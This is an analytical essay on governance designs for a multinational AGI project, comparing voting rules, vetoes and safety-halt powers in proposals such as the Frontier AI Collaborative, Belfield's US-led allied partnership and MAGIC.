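# Votes, vetoes and safety authority in published proposals for a joint AGI project

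## What a joint AGI project has to decide, and who could decide it

A joint AGI project is an organisation in which several countries together build, or pay for and oversee, the most advanced artificial intelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work. Since 2023, researchers and think tanks have drawn up several designs for such a project. Some would include both the United States and China, others would include only American allies, and in one, shareholders hold the votes. Every design has to specify whose agreement is needed to train a more powerful model, to let people use it, or to stop.

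### Why countries might build it together

The plainest argument for a joint project is financial. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, but a group of them could keep some technological independence. *Frontier AI initiative*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model, one at the leading edge, multiplies by 3.5 each year. At that rate, the cost rises more than fortyfold in three years.

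CFG also worries about how competition affects research, because commercial laboratories work under pressure to "release or perish". A publicly backed non-profit could spend longer making models reliable. The stated goal of CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, named after the European physics laboratory, is AI that people can trust.

A third argument concerns power. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a large enough "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement, could turn the first project to build AGI into a de facto world government. The series favours a coalition of democracies in that position over a single state.

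The money argument does little to persuade the United States, which can fund a project alone. For Washington, a joint project mostly means giving up some control, so the designs that include it tend to limit how much control the other members get. Forethought proposes that non-US countries have real influence over a small number of decisions while the US runs the project day to day. Whether that is fair depends heavily on which decisions those countries can influence.

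A joint project has two obvious alternatives. In the first, private firms go on building the strongest models under conditions set by someone else, not necessarily a government. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes plans for a self-regulatory organisation like the one that oversees American brokers. The firms would still choose when to train and what to sell, within the rules. In the second alternative, one government runs a national project and makes those choices itself. Forethought judges that its own joint design would carry significantly less risk of catastrophe than a US-only project, but this judgement appears in a series its researchers describe as closer to work in progress than their usual publications.

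### What governments have agreed to so far

No government had adopted a joint AGI project by early December 2026. The closest thing to one is a European laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched it on 2 December, and it will pool public computing capacity and private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

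EFAI has several countries and a laboratory that will work on frontier models, so it meets much of the definition, but it may be too small. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle*, 2026), or €160 million a year. CFG cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. The comparison is rough because EFAI also gets public computing time, but it seems more like a joint research laboratory than a joint AGI project. CFG was writing about an earlier Franco-German plan, apparently EFAI's forerunner. It listed governance among the choices still open and advised the founders to move away from decision by consensus.

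Most of the other international announcements of 2026 concern shared principles or watchdogs, which examine models that others build. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. In May, OpenAI had backed a US-led body with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) lists safety benchmarks and information sharing among the body's tasks. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China presents as a means of cooperation and global governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

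Agreeing to shared principles commits countries to less than a joint project would. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirms a "common responsibility" to build AI that is safe and widely available. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports on an initiative to use AI for scientific discovery and to widen researchers' access to computing. Neither the declaration nor the initiative gives the countries that sign it a vote on anyone's next model.

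### The decisions that matter

A charter for a joint project could regulate hundreds of things. Eight of them settle most of the distribution of power:

- Starting or enlarging a training run, the computation that produces a model. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, or arithmetic operations, so a charter can set a number above which a run needs permission.
- Pausing a run that has already begun, or pausing development altogether.
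- Deployment, which means letting people or organisations use a model while the developer keeps the model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.
- Weight release, which means giving those numbers to outsiders. Whoever copies the weights has the model, so nobody can undo a release.
- The model spec, the document that sets out how a model should behave and whose instructions it follows.
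- Choosing the director, or the company that does the building under contract.
- Admitting new members.
- Amending the charter.

These decisions do not all deserve the same voting threshold. A project can withdraw a deployed model that misbehaves, though it would lose some money and face some embarrassment, but it cannot undo a mistaken release of model weights. A clause in the model spec about whose orders take priority could matter more than how council seats are distributed, even though the spec looks like a technical document. Amendment ranks above the other seven decisions because a group with enough votes to amend can rewrite the rules for all of them.

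A council of member states, a smaller board, the director, the contractor, or a separate safety authority could make these decisions. If the charter doesn't assign a decision to any of them, whoever runs the computers will in practice make it.

### Votes in a body of five

Suppose five countries, A to E, set up a project. Under equal voting, each country has one vote. Under weighted voting, each has votes in proportion to what it pays. A has 40 of the 100 votes, B has 25, C has 15, and D and E have 10 each.

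A simple majority is more than half of the votes, and a supermajority is any higher threshold, such as two thirds. A double majority requires a proposal to pass two separate counts, such as more than half of the weighted votes and at least three of the five founding members. Founding members are countries that join at the start and hold rights that later members lack. A blocking minority is the smallest group whose refusal stops a decision. A member that can stop a decision alone has a veto.

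| Rule | Needed to pass | A and B together | Everyone except A | Smallest blocking group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, simple majority | 3 members | Fail | Pass | Any three |
| Equal votes, two thirds | 4 members | Fail | Pass | Any two |
| Weighted, simple majority | 51 votes | Pass with 65 | Pass with 60 | A and any one other |
| Weighted, two thirds | 67 votes | Fail with 65 | Fail with 60 | A alone |
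| Weighted, 85% | 85 votes | Fail with 65 | Fail with 60 | A alone, or B alone |
| Double majority | 51 votes and 3 members | Fail on members | Pass | A and any one other |

With weighted votes and a two-thirds rule, A has a veto even though the charter doesn't mention one, because the other four members have only 60 votes and need 67. In general, if a decision needs a fraction *q* of the votes, a member with a share *s* can block it alone whenever *s* > 1 − *q*. That means any share above a third under a two-thirds rule, and any share above 15% under an 85% rule, so C, with exactly 15 votes, could not block a decision alone under either. The International Monetary Fund works this way. Amendments and quota changes need 85% of the votes, and the United States is the only country with a large enough share to block them alone, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations,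 with their voting structures* (2026). The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, by contrast, have a veto written into the UN Charter.

A country whose veto depends on its share of the votes can also lose it when a new member joins, even if the voting rules stay the same. Suppose a sixth country joins with 25 new votes, raising the total to 125. A still has 40 votes, but that is now 32% of the total, and the other five countries can reach two thirds without it. The admission therefore changes who controls training, even if the accession treaty doesn't mention training. A country in A's position would want either a veto over admissions or a guaranteed minimum share of the votes.

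The power to block a decision is also different from the power to make one. Suppose member A has 52 votes and the other members have 48 between them. Under a weighted simple majority, A wins every vote alone. If a proposal also needs the support of three founding members, A needs two partners to pass anything, but it keeps its veto because the others have only 48 votes. Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought modelled its proposal, used a rule of roughly this type so that the dominant United States needed some support from other members.

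The effect of a voting rule also depends on the default, which is what happens if the vote fails. Take the original shares, where A has 40, and a two-thirds rule. If each new training run needs approval, A can prevent it. If a run continues until two thirds vote to pause it, A can keep it going against the wishes of all the others. The votes and the threshold are the same in both cases, but the effects on safety are opposite. A percentage is therefore of little use unless the proposal also states what is being voted on.

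Requiring unanimity makes it easy for countries to join, because none can be outvoted, but it slows decisions. Simple majority voting allows quick decisions but deters countries that expect to lose votes. Forethought reports that in the decades after the Second World War, about 45% of intergovernmental organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Many use different rules for different types of decision.

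### Two working examples

ITER, the project to build an experimental fusion reactor, is probably the closest existing parallel to a joint AGI project, because rival powers are paying for one large machine. According to Forethought, the European Union has 45.6% of the votes, in line with its contribution, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have 9.1% each. Under a simple majority rule, the EU would need one partner to pass a decision, and the other six could outvote it only if they all voted together. Under a two-thirds rule, the EU could block any decision alone.

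ITER's voting weights don't affect many important decisions. Its members must agree unanimously to elect the Director-General, set the budget, change how costs are shared, admit a member or amend the agreement. A country with 9.1% of the vote can block any of these decisions, just as the EU can, so vote shares alone are a poor guide to who holds power.

The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, protects large interests without giving them extra votes. Its Council has 36 members in four chambers: four large consumers of the relevant minerals, four large investors in seabed mining, four exporters, and 24 developing states. A substantive decision needs two thirds of the whole Council plus "a majority or tie vote in each chamber". Since a tie is enough to pass, three of the four investors must object to block a decision, compared with 13 Council members if there were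 no chambers. The Council must be unanimous to decide how benefits are distributed.

This was still not enough for the United States, which wanted weighted voting and, according to Forethought, stayed out when it did not get it. Forethought's overview is a self-described rough note, based on about twenty hours' work that relied heavily on conversations with language models, so its explanation of American motives deserves some caution. But a voting rule still has to attract the countries the project needs, which can compare it with what they would have outside.

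### What a safety authority can do

Voting measures what members want, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model is dangerous. Many designs therefore add a safety authority, a person or body responsible for judging risk. This authority can have one of three levels of power.

A safety authority with only advisory power tests the model and reports its findings, but others make the decision. The International Atomic Energy Agency has much the same role with nuclear material. Its inspectors report to its Board, which can refer a case to the Security Council, but the agency itself cannot act against the state concerned. Advice can influence a council's decision, especially if the authority is allowed to publish it, but a council in a hurry can ignore it.

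If the authority has a power to approve, the project may not take a given step until the authority agrees. Delay then favours caution, because training cannot start while the authority is undecided. But if the charter requires approval only before training and again before deployment, the authority may be unable to act on a worrying result halfway through training until the project seeks approval to deploy.

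A power to halt closes that gap because it lets the authority stop work already under way. But work continues until the authority acts, so the authority needs continuous access to test results and staff who can interpret them quickly. A charter can grant both powers. It can also tie them to a safety framework, a written policy that makes further training or deployment depend on test results and protective measures. The authority then applies criteria the members agreed on in advance.

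None of this is of much use unless we know who can overrule or dismiss the authority. In the five-country example, with the original weighted votes, if overruling a halt takes two thirds of the votes, A's support is enough to keep the halt in place against everyone else. If a simple majority can replace the authority's head, A and B can quickly do so and appoint someone more agreeable, even though the authority has the same formal power to halt as in the first case.

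There are four things to find out about any proposal. Who controls training, including the physical machines and the decision to enlarge a run? Who controls deployment, and do the same people control weight release? Who can stop training or deployment, whether by a vote, through a large share or on a safety finding, and who can reverse the stop? What does the proposal leave unspecified? A missing threshold or an unnamed appointing body is understandable in an early sketch, but in a dispute it leaves the decision to whoever already has the weights.

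## The Frontier AI Collaborative and a US-led allied partnership

One of the earliest designs leaves nearly all of this open. In July 2023, eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities sketched four institutions through which countries could manage advanced AI together. Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divided the work like this:

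- A Commission on Frontier AI would help experts reach a shared view of the opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would give a broad group of countries access to cutting-edge AI.
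- An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together to work on technical safety.

Only the Collaborative could be a joint AGI project, and whether it is one depends on which part of the paper you read.

### Buying models or building them

The Collaborative's first purpose is to bring AI to people whom commercial developers serve badly. Ho and colleagues note that private firms' models may work poorly in some languages, reflect the wrong values or be priced too high for wide use, and that firms restrict access to protect their secrets. The second purpose, which they call more speculative, is geopolitical. A coalition with its own powerful AI could offer membership to countries that agree to regulate more strictly or to limit military AI. Its members would also have less to fear from falling behind in a race.

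The Collaborative would be an international public-private partnership. Member states and development programmes would pool their money, and AI companies would supply much of the technology. It's unclear whether the Collaborative would train models itself. It "promotes access" to AI in the paper's abstract but "develops and distributes" AI in the introduction. A table matching institutions to tasks has a "yes" for distributing AI to underserved countries and only a "maybe" for developing it. The text on the Collaborative is the same in an earlier and a later version of the paper, so the ambiguity isn't left over from a revision. Buying the technology looks like the default, because Ho and colleagues cite the cost of developing advanced systems as the reason to contract with existing developers.

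Their precedents don't settle the matter either, because they are very different organisations. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies and promises them a market in advance. A Collaborative like Gavi would be a large customer. The International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank holds a stock of reactor fuel, and a Collaborative like it would hold model weights and decide which countries may use them. The United States proposed the Atomic Development Authority in 1946, but it was never created. According to *International AI Institutions* (2023), a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), it would have had a monopoly over nuclear activities. A Collaborative like that would resemble the exclusive consortium that other researchers proposed in 2023.

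### No governing body and no votes

Ho and colleagues describe no governing body for the Collaborative and propose no voting rule or veto. They don't say who would approve a training run or a deployment, or whether the companies in the partnership would vote alongside the governments.

The closest Ho and colleagues come to a rule is on membership. They think it may be necessary to exclude states that are likely to use AI in non-peaceful ways, or to admit only states that accept a wider governance regime. They also want the Collaborative to have a clear mandate and its members to understand the risks well enough to accept restrictions on the movement of model weights. They don't specify who would decide which states are likely to misuse AI. They are slightly more specific about the Commission, which they say should have broad geographic representation in its main decision-making bodies and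 might approve key documents by consensus, as the IPCC does.

A survey of four institutions can't design each in detail. Ho (2023), a summary also called *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, lists the practical design of the institutional models among the remaining tasks. The missing detail matters more for the Collaborative than for the Commission, because if the Collaborative can't agree, someone may still be running a powerful AI model, whereas disagreement in the Commission only stops it from publishing a report.

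How much the gap matters depends on whether the Collaborative buys access to a model, pays a company to develop one or trains its own. If it buys access through an API, it sends requests to a model whose weights stay with the company, and the company decides when to train, how the model behaves and when to retire it. The Collaborative can bargain over price and languages and choose which countries to serve, but its only influence over training is that of a big customer. If it pays a company to develop a new model, it can write conditions into the contract, such as safety tests before delivery. If it trains a model itself, it has to make all the decisions that a charter should assign, without any rules for making them.

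Another weakness of buying access is that the Collaborative would need companies to loosen their restrictions on access to their models, and those restrictions are part of the case for the Collaborative.

### Safety work in other institutions

Ho and colleagues assign safety research to the AI Safety Project, which is modeled on ITER and CERN. It would have large computing resources and access to leading AI models through agreements with their developers. Its researchers might discover that a model was dangerous, but the proposal gives them no power to stop anyone from training or using it. They would also depend on the cooperation of the companies whose models they study.

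The Governance Organization would set standards, but it isn't obvious that these would bind the Collaborative. Several of the bodies that Ho and colleagues offer as models, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, mainly check whether countries have adopted good regulations. Each country then regulates its own firms. The Collaborative would belong to many countries, so it would have no obvious national regulator unless its host country took on the role. The standards could therefore apply to every national developer but not to the Collaborative. A founding treaty could fix this by letting the Governance Organization inspect the Collaborative and halt its training runs, but Ho and colleagues don't propose that.

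The Collaborative therefore has no safety authority of its own, whether to advise, approve or halt. Ho and colleagues do expect it to carry out some safety research, and they suggest that with more money it could take over the Safety Project's role. They worry that a separate Safety Project would draw researchers away from the companies where the risks arise and struggle to get access to the best models. Researchers inside the Collaborative would have neither problem if it built its own models, which is a decent argument for giving it the role. But they would work for the organisation whose models they were judging.

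The Collaborative's one means of improving safety is to withhold access. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review, similarly suggests that sharing AI resources as an incentive could attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. Withholding access might change how member states regulate AI, but it would do little about a dangerous model inside the Collaborative. It also works only while the Collaborative's technology is clearly better than what countries can get elsewhere.

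### Wide access and dangerous models

Ho and colleagues' most serious doubt about the Collaborative is that it could spread dangerous technology. It can only achieve its aims by giving many countries access to advanced AI, or shared control of it, but the most capable systems are general-purpose and people can copy them. The problem is worst for what Ho and colleagues call "protective" uses, such as repairing security flaws in critical infrastructure, because a model that can find flaws to fix can also find them for an attacker. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023) described a difficult tension between sharing the benefits of AI and preventing the spread of dangerous systems.

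Model weights are harder to control than the nuclear fuel in a fuel bank. A reactor uses up its fuel, and nobody can copy a shipment, but anyone who obtains leaked weights can copy them indefinitely. The lack of a rule on who may release or transfer weights is therefore probably the most serious omission in the design.

Ho and colleagues also doubt that access alone would achieve much, because countries need education, infrastructure and local businesses to make use of AI, and these are expensive. They are unsure whether the Collaborative would be a better way to help underserved countries than other development programmes.

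LawAI expected critics to focus on participation. Veale and colleagues had already complained that many "AI for Good" initiatives involve people from the Global South only superficially, without giving them the resources to take part properly. The Collaborative could face the same complaint because it promises poorer countries access but not a vote. LawAI also reports a broader objection from Howard, who argues that central control over access to frontier AI would favour companies that are already powerful and anyone willing to steal a model. This objection is stronger against a monopoly than against a Collaborative that buys models on the open market.

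### Belfield's four institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) also described four institutions, but designed them to support one another. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote the paper in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025.

The first institution is national regulation of training runs above a threshold, then 10²⁶ FLOP. The second is an International AI Agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would harmonise national rules and check compliance. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the Agency had not found compliant. The fourth, a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI, would train models itself.

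The partnership would itself carry out the largest training runs "on the path to AGI". Belfield estimates that by 2030 such a run could reach 10²⁹ FLOP and use five gigawatts of power, with a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. The partnership would start with a pilot project and then decide every one to two years whether to pay for a bigger cluster of chips.

The United States would lead the partnership. Possible members include the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and European allies such as France and the Netherlands. Companies could include the chip firms NVIDIA, ASML and TSMC, the large cloud providers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the risk of espionage and theft.

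### Consultation instead of votes

Belfield considers having the members decide by consensus, by a simple majority with one vote per country, or by a mixture of equal votes and extra votes for larger contributors, as in the International Monetary Fund. Belfield objects that all three risk either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. Belfield thinks it more likely that the US Government would make the decisions and inform or consult the other members, who would have no explicit decision-making rights.

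This dismisses weighted voting too quickly. If the United States held more than half of the weighted votes, it would face neither danger under a simple majority rule, and the charter could still require wider support for a few decisions, such as releasing model weights, roughly as Forethought later proposed. Belfield's prediction may still be right, but if so, it would be because the United States has the bargaining power to refuse even a voting rule that would suit it.

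Instead of votes, allies would have "voice" and "exit", which Belfield borrows from the economist Albert Hirschman. They could negotiate terms before joining, raise objections later and leave. The United States would have to keep most of them more or less satisfied because it needs their resources. Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips, using equipment from ASML in the Netherlands, and Canada and France have cheap, plentiful energy. If the United States shut its allies out, they could try to build a rival project, though Belfield doubts that they would get far. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China.

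Leaving is a weak substitute for a vote. The clusters would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies, so a country that left could not take the machines or the model weights. It could withhold its contribution to the next cluster, which gives Taiwan and the Netherlands real leverage, because chips become outdated within a few years and the project would need new ones. A country that mostly contributed researchers or money would have less. No ally could stop a single reckless decision by leaving, since the damage might come long before the next cluster.

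*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a closely related open research question about what other countries can do if a party with sole control of AI development breaks an agreement to share the benefits. The Manhattan Project isn't an encouraging precedent. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists but had no part in the decisions and were denied access to the bomb after the war.

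The lack of votes also undermines part of Belfield's case for the partnership. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. It ranks first on safety and resistance to misuse partly because it includes "several decision-makers", but under the governance section it has only one.

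The argument still partly holds, because allies who know about training runs and risk assessments would make it harder for a US president to prepare a secret attack, even if they couldn't vote against it. But this knowledge is less useful than the ability to stop the attack. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a unified project that its signatories could continue to restrict as needed, and raises the concern that it might become powerful compared with any one of them. In Belfield's partnership, the allies have no formal means of restricting the project, and its power would be mostly American.

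The same paper contains a way to give allies a real veto. In the section on chips, Belfield describes "multiparty control", in which the chips for a training run start working only after every party has approved the run with a cryptographic signature. Belfield compares this to distributing a veto, but mentions it as a way to make smuggled chips useless. Belfield doesn't suggest giving signing keys to Japan and the Netherlands, but if the partnership did so, either country could stop a training run before it began, whatever the charter said about consultation.

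### Who would approve training and release

National regulators have the strongest safety powers in Belfield's scheme. At first, companies would only notify the government of a frontier training run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval before starting, as they do for rocket launches. Regulators could also decide whether to allow deployment, based on independent tests, and could demand further tests or protective measures. Evaluators could also test the model during training, which might reveal a problem before the run ends.

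Belfield wrote these rules with companies in mind and doesn't say how they would apply to the partnership. The cluster would be on American soil, so the regulator would presumably be American, and the US Government would then be approving training runs in a project it leads. Belfield calls for strong oversight by Congress and the courts, which would be a check on the president, but allies couldn't use it.

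The International AI Agency would be the outside check. Belfield suggests it could oversee the partnership and any transfer of weights. It could audit data centres, monitor chips remotely and perhaps carry out inspections, but Belfield gives it no power to halt a run. Its findings would matter because a state that broke the rules would lose access to advanced chips under the Secure Chips Agreement. It is hard to imagine that penalty being applied to the United States, because Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cut off the country that protects them, or at least threaten to.

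Timing is the other problem, because Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build but forecasts enormous training runs by 2030. He notes that the nuclear agency agreed its standard inspection rules thirteen years after its founding. LawAI reports the same worry from Sepasspour and Law, who traced how slowly the nuclear agency gained its powers, from its creation in 1957 to stronger verification in 1997. Even the first step has been partly reversed, because the American rules that Belfield hoped to build on came from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. If the partnership started before the Agency existed, Washington would choose the partnership's safety checks. Belfield does want the pilot project to set an example, with risk assessment and testing before, during and after training.

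After training, the partnership could keep the weights and offer API access to users in all member countries, or it could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer access locally. Belfield compares the second option to an enrichment plant that ships uranium to power stations, with inspectors watching for diversion. This option would give allies more than consultation, because a government with a licensed copy on its own territory wouldn't depend on Washington to keep the service running. But it would also create more places from which someone could steal the weights. Belfield doesn't say who would grant the licences or who could revoke them.

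### What companies may decide

The two designs give companies very different amounts of power. The table compares them and lists the Collaborative's two possible forms separately. The entries for the buying version are based on how API contracts normally work, since Ho and colleagues don't discuss this.

| Decision | Collaborative that buys access | Collaborative that builds | Allied partnership |
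|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | The company | Unspecified | US Government, after consultation |
| Deploy the model | The company, within the contract | Unspecified | The partnership, or licensed bodies in member countries |
| Hold the weights | The company | The Collaborative | The partnership, perhaps also licensed bodies |
| Halt work for safety | The company or its national regulator | Unspecified | US Government, perhaps through a regulator |
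| Train frontier models outside the project | Companies remain free to do so | Companies remain free to do so | Increasingly difficult without access to chips |

If the Collaborative buys access, very little changes for the companies, which gain a large customer and keep control of their models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* mentions a suggestion by Dennis and colleagues that benefit sharing might even appeal to leading AI states as a way to increase their share of the global market. It would presumably appeal to the companies for the same reason.

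Belfield wants companies to join the partnership willingly and make money from it. The model is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed the F-35 aircraft with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor and other firms from several countries as subcontractors. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. Nationalising the AI companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would provoke a legal and political fight. The Defense Production Act, probably the government's main legal tool, mostly lets it require companies to fill its orders first. Companies would therefore be in a good position to bargain over profits and access before they signed up.

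Their position would weaken later if the pilot went well, because chipmakers would then sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it for a set period. Belfield stresses that this would not ban private frontier training, but a company without the latest chips would have to train smaller models, adapt the partnership's models or join. Belfield accepts that this would concentrate power further, from perhaps four frontier projects to perhaps one.

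Inside the partnership, the main contractor's engineers would still run the machines. They would be the first to see a worrying test result and would probably write much of the model spec. Belfield doesn't say whether the contractor could refuse to start a run it considered unsafe, or whether the US Government could order it to continue.

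## The Multinational AGI Consortium and the plan that followed it

Belfield's partnership would constrain private developers by buying the best chips before they could, but training a frontier model would stay legal. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis had already proposed a stricter plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (October 2023), in which a single institution would develop advanced AI and its member states would ban everyone else from doing so.

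Hausenloy and colleagues argue for a monopoly because they think testing a finished model, as some 2023 proposals relied on auditors to do, comes too late. A system might gain dangerous abilities quickly during training, so they want constant oversight and a way to abort a run. They conclude that all such runs must happen in one central facility. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because inspectors can watch several data centres at once. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), outlines a draft treaty that works this way. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve each large run that the treaty allows, and MIRI would also let a joint technical body pause a run that looked alarming.

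### A ban on large training runs

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. To make it exclusive, they propose banning training runs above a fixed amount of computation everywhere else. They note that AGI has no agreed definition, but the ban doesn't need one because it applies to any training run above the limit. They suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold Belfield used a year later. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets the threshold for its approval rule at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit suggested for MAGIC.

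Member states would order cloud providers to refuse larger runs, and would check that other members did the same. Providers already track how much computing their customers use, so Hausenloy and colleagues see no need for new monitoring inside each country. Later, members would also restrict exports of advanced chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

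In a footnote, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two thresholds instead of one. National authorities would monitor and audit training runs above a lower "Frontier Threshold", and runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be "prohibited by default". "By default" leaves room for exceptions, but they don't say who could grant one.

The threshold would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, it would fall by a factor of about 1,000 in ten years, and the cap would have to drop from 10²⁴ to about 10²¹ FLOP to stop the same models. A single Nvidia H100 chip, running at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could do that much computing in about a month. By contrast, the researcher Lennart Heim thought in 2023 that fewer than 100 actors could assemble enough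 chips for a leading model. Lowering the threshold therefore enlarges the monopoly, and whoever sets it decides how much AI research is legal.

MAGIC's own facility would be cut off from the internet. Its scientists would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and risk prison if they revealed secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site, such as Singapore. The choice of site affects who has power. A laboratory in Singapore would leave neither the United States nor China in physical control of the machines, whereas Belfield's clusters would be in the United States, under American guard.

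### Match, expand or stop

MAGIC's rule for building more capable models has three parts:

1. Start with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant the level of GPT-4, and look for designs that people can interpret and whose abilities have known limits. The goal is to match existing capabilities with a model that is "provably safe".
2. If that works, slowly build more capable models.
3. If MAGIC can't prove safety, stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

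The default is cautious, because work stops when safety is in doubt. This resembles a power to approve, but Hausenloy and colleagues never say who would decide whether a proof of safety is good enough. They also don't say how large a step still counts as slow, although they could easily have set a limit on the increase in FLOP from one model to the next.

Hausenloy and colleagues discuss the thresholds, the site and a possible "compute bank" for researchers elsewhere in their footnotes, but don't name a judge there either. The closest candidate is a "monitoring agency", mentioned once in the main text, which would make sure that the best safety techniques are in use. They don't say who would appoint it, whether it would be part of MAGIC or what would happen if it objected. They also don't describe a council, vote shares, a veto or a director. They say they are offering a vision of the future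 and leaving out political feasibility and legislative detail, so it would be unfair to judge the paper as if it were a charter.

The gap still matters, because very different organisations would fit the three-part rule. Suppose MAGIC has built a model as capable as the best in existence, and eight of its ten safety teams think it is safe enough to go further. A director who wants results might well go ahead. If every member state had to agree, one nervous government could stop the project for years. If work continued until two thirds of the members voted to stop it, a reckless minority could keep it going.

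The standard of proof is also very high. Miotti, one of the three researchers, wrote soon afterwards that AI experts don't know how to demonstrate that a powerful system is safe. If MAGIC applied its rule literally, it might match the models of 2023 and then make no further advance for decades. Governments that had paid for the laboratory would then press for a looser standard, and the proposal doesn't say who would judge safety and have to resist that pressure.

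### Many countries in the ban, few in the laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join the moratorium, since that makes it more effective, but they want few participants in the most advanced research so that secrets are easier to keep. The United States and China might champion the project with an initial coalition, and all other countries would get an early promise that they could join. MAGIC would choose researchers for their expertise, after checking for conflicts of interest and security risks, and would try to represent many countries.

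The first benefits for members outside the laboratory would probably be scientific results like those of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Sharing these results costs almost nothing, so every member could have them. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose systems, members would share the economic gains.

It's much less clear what influence these members would have. Hausenloy and colleagues say that countries on the sidelines of the AI race could "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development", but accept that some members may have no access to MAGIC's internal research. A government without that access couldn't tell whether the laboratory had met its own safety standard, so even if it had a vote, it would have to rely on a summary from the people who wanted to continue.

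Having a citizen on the staff wouldn't help a member government much. A Brazilian scientist who saw an alarming test result would presumably break the law by telling the Brazilian government. MAGIC would also vet its research before sharing it with outside scientists, including those from member countries. This vetting makes sense because a method for getting more out of a small model might make the largest models far more dangerous. But it lets the laboratory, or someone whom Hausenloy and colleagues don't name, control what member countries know.

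Leaving MAGIC would be harder than leaving Belfield's partnership, because a departing country would lose its share of the benefits and face export controls on chips. Taiwan or the Netherlands could credibly threaten to leave because MAGIC would need them to enforce those controls, but most members would have no such leverage. They would give up the right to train large models in exchange for products, greater safety and a promise of fairness.

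Hausenloy and colleagues mention that member states might deploy MAGIC's systems, but they don't say whether those states would hold the model weights or only use a service that MAGIC could cut off.

### Thresholds and a kill switch

In *Taking control*, a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Miotti (2023) gave MAGIC more duties and renamed the two thresholds. Below the "danger threshold", companies could train models freely. Between the danger threshold and the "moratorium threshold", they would have to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Above the moratorium threshold, only MAGIC could train models. MAGIC would also set the thresholds, define acceptable risk and certify the regulators.

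The countries in the treaty would meet at least once a year to discuss changes to the moratorium threshold, but Miotti leaves the final decision to MAGIC. MAGIC would therefore regulate its own competitors, and it could extend its monopoly by lowering the threshold. The proposal sets no voting rule for the meeting or for MAGIC.

In *Taking control*, "MAGIC researchers and world leaders" would judge the safety of MAGIC's models. The project could build powerful systems once they had "compelling evidence" that it could do so safely. That is a lower bar than proof, and Miotti doesn't say what would happen if the researchers were convinced and the leaders weren't, or if the leaders disagreed among themselves.

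Miotti is much stricter with companies than with MAGIC. The paper criticizes companies' safety frameworks because each company decides for itself how much risk is worth taking, with no outside enforcement. That is a good criticism, but it also applies to MAGIC. Holding MAGIC to the same standard would require a regulator that MAGIC didn't certify.

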